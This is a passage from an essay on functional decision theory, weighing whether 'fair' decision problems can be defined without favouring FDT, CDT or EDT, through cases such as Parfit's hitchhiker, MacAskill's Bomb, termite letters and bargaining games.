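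Yudkowsky and Soares use larger figures, in which the traveller would pay $1,000, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he is equally reliable with honest and dishonest passengers, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, counting the 1% he wrongly leaves behind, while people who wouldn't pay lose $990,000. They point out that the problem has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. They suspect the framing explains this, since dying in the desert is a vivid image and cheating your rescuer is a betrayal. Causal decision theorists can use that suggestion to argue that if people think the traveller should pay because she promised to, or because she owes the driver her life, their intuition is about morality and isn't evidence about what serves her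 interests.

No real person reads faces as well as the driver, but Yudkowsky argues that dispositions would matter even if outcomes depended on them only to a degree of 0.0001. Suppose that being the sort of person who pays raises the traveller's chance of rescue by 0.0001, and that she values her life at $1,000,000. The extra chance is worth about $100, which covers the reward unless she was almost certain to get a lift anyway. People do pick up something about each other's honesty from faces and voices, so on this view decision-determined problems are common and Newcomb's problem is an extreme example.

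Causalists usually reply that reputation can explain the common cases. People who cheat become known for it, and people who pay what they promised find it easier to get help later. CDT already takes these ordinary effects of paying into account. The reply is a good explanation of why people usually benefit from being honest, and it rules out many of the everyday examples Yudkowsky might want to use. But it doesn't cover a traveller who will never see the driver again and whose conduct nobody else will hear about. Nor does it apply to Newcomb's problem, where Neal explicitly stipulates that players have no reason to influence later predictions. He thinks this probably means that nobody can play twice. A causal decision theorist therefore has to say that the traveller should keep her $100, and that she was unlucky to meet a driver who could tell she would.

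### Three wordings of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares have described fair problems in different ways, and the differences affect which problems qualify. The 2010 paper defines fairness in terms of decision-types. Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker both count as fair under this definition, because even a traveller who dies in the desert has a decision-type for the choice she would have faced in town.

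*Fair problem class*, an entry on the wiki Arbital that Yudkowsky last edited in January 2017, defines a fair problem as one in which payoffs depend only on agents' "choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm". In his example, agents choose between X and Y. The problem is fair if everyone who chooses X gets $10, and unfair if the money goes only to agents who choose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A policy is what an agent would do for each thing it might observe, so the definition plainly allows a predictor who considers what you would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. Read broadly, it also allows someone to pay you today for what you would do in an entirely different problem.

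The FDT paper counts a problem as fair only if the agent has no false beliefs about it and nothing affects the outcome except her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that fails this test, in which a mind reader pays a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents would miss out on the money because of a choice that belongs to another problem. "Behaviour" must still include what an agent would do as well as what she does, or the hitchhiker problem wouldn't count as fair.

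The condition about beliefs is new in the FDT paper. Without it, a problem could count as fair even if the agent had been told that the left button pays when in fact the right one does. The condition also excludes a predictor who secretly penalises evidentialists.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "more unfair to EDT than is generally supposed". An evidentialist refuses to smoke because she believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But if everyone around her follows EDT, nobody smokes, and smoking can't be correlated with anything. For her belief to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do, and be ignorant of her own desire to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. This is awkward for them, because earlier in the paper they cite EDT's poor performance on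 the smoking lesion as independent evidence that EDT is irrational.

They offer a replacement that doesn't depend on false beliefs. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidentialist who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that her house has no termites, even though it does nothing to prevent or remove them. If one house in ten is infested, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average and people who would refuse lose $100,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

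Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win in every possible problem, since someone can always offer a prize to people who don't follow it. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems as a whole. They also say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

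## Whether "fair" can be defined without favouring one theory

The claim that FDT does best across fair problems is only as clear as the account of which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their account is unfinished, because nobody has yet formally defined fairness. Their critics doubt that anyone could do so without first deciding which theory is right.

### What the outcome depends on

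Under the FDT paper's definition, the outcome of a fair problem must depend only on the agent's behaviour in it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on the paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser doesn't control. On that reading, Newcomb's problem is unfair by the paper's definition. An evidentialist will say that evidential dependence is what matters, and Schwarz thinks EDT would often do better than FDT by that standard.

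The three theories give different answers about the opaque box and the smoking lesion:

| Meaning of "depends on the choice" | Contents of the opaque box | Presence of the lesion | Best choices on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is evidence about it | Depends | Depends | One-box, don't smoke |
| The choice causes it | Doesn't depend | Doesn't depend | Two-box, smoke |
| It would differ if the chooser's decision procedure had a different output | Depends, if the predictor models her | Doesn't depend | One-box, smoke |

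The last column lists what EDT, CDT and FDT recommend, in that order, so each theory gets full marks on its own reading.

Nobody can take the word "only" literally, because a gambler's winnings depend on how the coin lands as well as on how she bets, and that doesn't make a coin toss unfair. Causalists therefore need a narrower complaint. They can say that a coin has the same chance of landing heads whoever is betting, while the predictor gives full boxes almost exclusively to one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the predictor does this only because of what the choosers are going to do. But the definition was supposed to settle whether that makes the unequal treatment fair.

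Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that the causalist's dominance argument isn't neutral either, so they compare earnings instead. But if "earnings in fair problems" also depends on how we imagine different choices, they still have no neutral way to choose between the theories. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) says that citing FDT's success in the classic cases begs the question. Causalists think two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and the theories disagree about what "expected utility" should mean.

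Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter in FDT's favour. Suppose the opaque box is empty. Schwarz says the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He allows that if the predictor is very reliable, the question can also be read so that "you would get a million" is true. But he points out that the long-run earnings of FDT agents are no evidence about what an English sentence means. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to talk about what would happen if FDT recommended a different act, instead of what would happen if the agent acted differently. That would make their position clearer, but a causalist could still ask why she should care what would happen if FDT recommended something else.

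FDT's reading also requires a fact about whether the predictor's model runs the same procedure as the chooser. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each sum. If it means the opposite abroad, the two calculators do the same calculation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves makes one of these descriptions correct rather than the other. If he is right, how we interpret the predictor's symbols determines whether the contents of the box depend on the choice in FDT's sense.

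One commenter replied that a difference in notation doesn't matter, because anyone can translate one calculator's answers into the other's. Likewise, if a chooser says "one box" and the model of her outputs "une boîte", she can still work out what follows. This reply resolves the calculator case, but not the question of how rough a model can be before the prediction stops depending on the chooser's procedure.

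MacAskill presses this point by imagining a physical condition that inclines people to one-box and also, through some mechanism, puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing here, as it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. If a person instead inspects the condition and fills the boxes accordingly, MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to switch to one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that an extra person in the chain should matter so much. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that they needn't switch, because the condition is still upstream of the decision no matter who reads it. This seems the better account of FDT, which is concerned with whether a forecast tracks the chooser's procedure, not with who makes the forecast.

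### Scoring acts or scoring agents

Greene proposes conditions for a good test that don't rely on any of the three readings. He compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who vary one thing, hold the irrelevant factors steady and see what changes. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks it would be odd if being rational made some of them do worse. He also borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Choosing at random wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, however people justify it.

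Greene asks that agents in a test have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that the conditions for a reward make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem passes, because the condition for the reward is a prediction that the agent will one-box. A causalist can accept all of this. Greene thinks the two sides really disagree about what the experiment should vary. Two-boxing does better if the experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, while one-boxing theories do better if it varies the theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond.

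Greene prefers to vary the theory, but this doesn't fully support FDT. If the predictor made his forecast before the chooser was born, her choice of theory can't have affected it. Greene thinks that experiment tests whatever produced the chooser, not how rationally she decides. Under FDT, she should still one-box, provided the forecast came from a good enough model of her. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test.

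In MacAskill's example Bomb, the score for the act differs greatly from the score for the agent. A chooser must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying she had predicted "right". The chooser is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

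CDT and EDT both require her to pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT requires her to take the bomb, which violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best payoff. He thinks any plausible theory has to satisfy it.

The result is different if the scoring starts before the prediction. People who would take the right box lose $100 almost every time. People who would take the left box even after reading the note lose nothing, except that one in a trillion trillion of them burns to death. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy on average unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

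Abram Demski, who works on theories like FDT, defends this way of scoring in his comments on the critique. He says that a decision problem should always be stated with an account of how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction supplies prior probabilities, the chances of each situation before the agent observes anything, and he scores each policy by its expected value under them. He compares a chooser who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls it foolish.

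The construction affects even what FDT recommends. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated chooser saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken the left box for free, so the predictor must have made one of its rare mistakes if a real chooser finds a bomb there. Paying the $100 then doesn't make a bomb more likely, and this commenter thinks a theory like FDT would recommend paying. FDT makes the shocking recommendation to take the left box despite the bomb only if the simulated chooser also saw a bomb.

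MacAskill uses a choice of sandwich to object to scoring choices by prior probabilities. Someone expects to prefer avocado, but tastes both fillings and finds that she prefers hummus. She should choose hummus, but he thinks scoring by her prior would favour avocado. Demski replies that a policy can specify what to do for each thing she might learn. Even by the prior, "choose whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "choose avocado whatever happens". This answers the sandwich example, but not Bomb, where the best policy by the prior still requires someone to burn.

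Demski thinks the FDT paper should have included a simple setting in which its claims were precise, and he suggests single-player extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree of chance events and choices, with a payoff at the end of each branch and a record of what the player knows at each choice. Game theorists often require a strategy to be best from every later point in the tree as well as from the start. Demski requires only that it be best from the start, which gives the best policy according to updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. These games have no way to reward a player for following a particular theory, so there is no need to define "fair". The setting doesn't cover games with several players, or agents who are unsure about logic and mathematics.

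This defines a precise class of problems without mentioning any theory, but it doesn't provide a neutral way of scoring them, because causalists deny that a choice late in the tree should depend on chance outcomes that the player now knows didn't happen. Schwarz prefers to compare how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". He thinks selfish CDT agents usually do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, since the money is already in the boxes and the blackmail has already happened. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

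*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, compares a test like Schwarz's to offering someone a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $10 on tails, then criticising her for accepting because the coin was secretly going to land tails. The comparison isn't quite right, because the gambler doesn't know how the coin will land, while the chooser in Bomb has read the note.

The essay's stronger argument is that CDT and EDT also have to give up attractive principles. It uses an example from the philosopher Jack Spencer, in which one box always holds $40 and two others hold $100 between them. If the predictor expects a player to take the $40, he puts $50 in each of the other two. If he expects her to take one of those two, he leaves it empty and puts all $100 in the other. A causal decision theorist never takes the $40, because with the contents held fixed, at least one of the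 other two boxes must have an expected value of $50 or more. If the predictor is good, she therefore gets nothing almost every time.

Now suppose that she can either enter this game or take $10 and leave, and that the predictor will make his forecast only after she enters. She foresees that she would win almost nothing, so she takes the $10, even though she could have entered and taken the $40. The essay argues that this choice is at least as strange as what FDT recommends in Bomb. The comparison doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs, but makes it harder to reject FDT just because of one very unattractive result.

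### Which agent to build

Both critics think Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two questions. MacAskill points out that a theory of which acts are rational need not be a good procedure for people to follow, just as knowing what counts as winning at chess doesn't tell you how to play well. He thinks a causal decision theorist can assess dispositions as well as acts by their effects, so she can say it is best to be a person who cooperates even though defecting is sometimes the right act. The best procedure for a real person would also depend on her surroundings and how much calculation she can manage, so it probably wouldn't look much like FDT, CDT or EDT.

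Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider how its dispositions affect the situations it will face. But the engineer could also change what the agent wants. A proud enough agent will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if it follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. One commenter objected that this blurs the difference between goals and strategies. If the engineer can adjust the goals until a bad strategy works, we can no longer use the agent's success to judge which decision theory is better.

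Demski accepts the distinction between acts and procedures, but thinks the two should agree. He says causal and evidential decision theorists, judging by their own standards, would often choose to follow FDT in later problems, while an FDT agent would choose FDT again. Causalists can reply, as they did about Gloria, that a disposition worth having may still lead to a bad act.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post, proposes a compromise that keeps FDT's practical recommendations but explains them as a way of cooperating with your past self rather than as part of decision theory. Two-boxers could accept much of this, since they already agree that committing early is advantageous. One reader objected that the post gives up on settling what "rational" means, which the reader considered more important than making the recommendations easier to accept.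 Under this compromise, Newcomb's problem could be a fair test of commitments without being a test of rational acts.

### Problems that resist classification

People who agree to score policies still have trouble saying which problems are fair. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that someone copies Fiona, the FDT agent in their paper, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule treats everyone who makes the same choice alike, so it passes the test in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. But Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare her result with how a CDT agent does when the rule punishes people who act like him. They don't know a principled way to make such substitutions for problems in general.

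Greene's condition might exclude this game, because the penalty refers to a follower of a particular theory. But some ordinary situations also penalise a way of reasoning. A driver who takes a back road to avoid traffic will find it congested if all the other drivers reason as she does, though nobody set up the traffic to punish that reasoning.

Schwarz offers a case in which he thinks FDT agents have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents didn't have children in this situation, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT he should have children, while under CDT he should not. A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because the two agents face different prospects. The CDT agent has a better life if he doesn't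 have children, while the FDT agent must count the risk of never having existed. This objection resembles Rachel's complaint that she never had Irene's options, but here it comes from a defender of FDT.

Bargaining also causes trouble for Yudkowsky's definition. Suppose two players can split $10 if the second accepts the first's proposal, and otherwise both get nothing. The second player follows something like FDT. If the first player is a rock with "$9 for me" painted on it, she takes the remaining $1, because refusing wouldn't have changed what is on the rock. But if a person demands $9 because he expects her to give in, she refuses, since giving in would encourage such demands. He does better to offer an even split. The same demand gets the rock $9 and the person nothing, so the game is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition. It would be awkward for FDT's defenders if playing against someone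 who follows their own theory didn't count as a fair test. They can answer that a person can't get the rock's advantage by building one to make the demand for him, because the second player can treat it as his demand and refuse.

In another game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player can predict the other perfectly. The weaker player knows this and writes 9, so the stronger player writes 1 and earns $1, less than she would have earned if she were worse at prediction.

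The same thing can happen in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", where the chooser has more computing power than the predictor. She can work out what he predicted before she chooses, and once she knows what is in the box, she may as well take the $1,000 too. The predictor can't fully simulate her, but he can foresee that she will take both, so he leaves the box empty. Demski acknowledges that simple formal versions of theories like FDT fail in such problems, and treats this as something a better account of dependence should fix.

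It is hard to say whether this version is fair. The predictor cares only about what the chooser will do, but how well he can predict her depends on how she thinks, so two people who would make the same choice could find different amounts in their boxes. This difference might disappear if the game were repeated many times and the predictor learned to predict both people from their past choices. One can also set fairness aside and ask whether a problem resembles one that agents really face. Agents do bargain with less capable opponents, so a theory that handles such bargaining badly has a weakness whether or not the test is fair.

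A formal definition could call a problem fair if its payoffs depend only on the players' choices. This works when the players choose independently, but it has trouble when they respond to predictions of each other. Suppose one player cooperates only with people who have blue eyes, and a second cooperates only with people who would cooperate with the first. The first player is plainly unfair. The second seems to care only about choices, but if brown-eyed people have learned not to cooperate with the first player, their eye colour lowers their payoff with the second player too. Requiring all the other players to be fair would make the definition circular. Ranking players by complexity, and letting each refer only to simpler ones, would avoid the circularity but might exclude players who seem fair.
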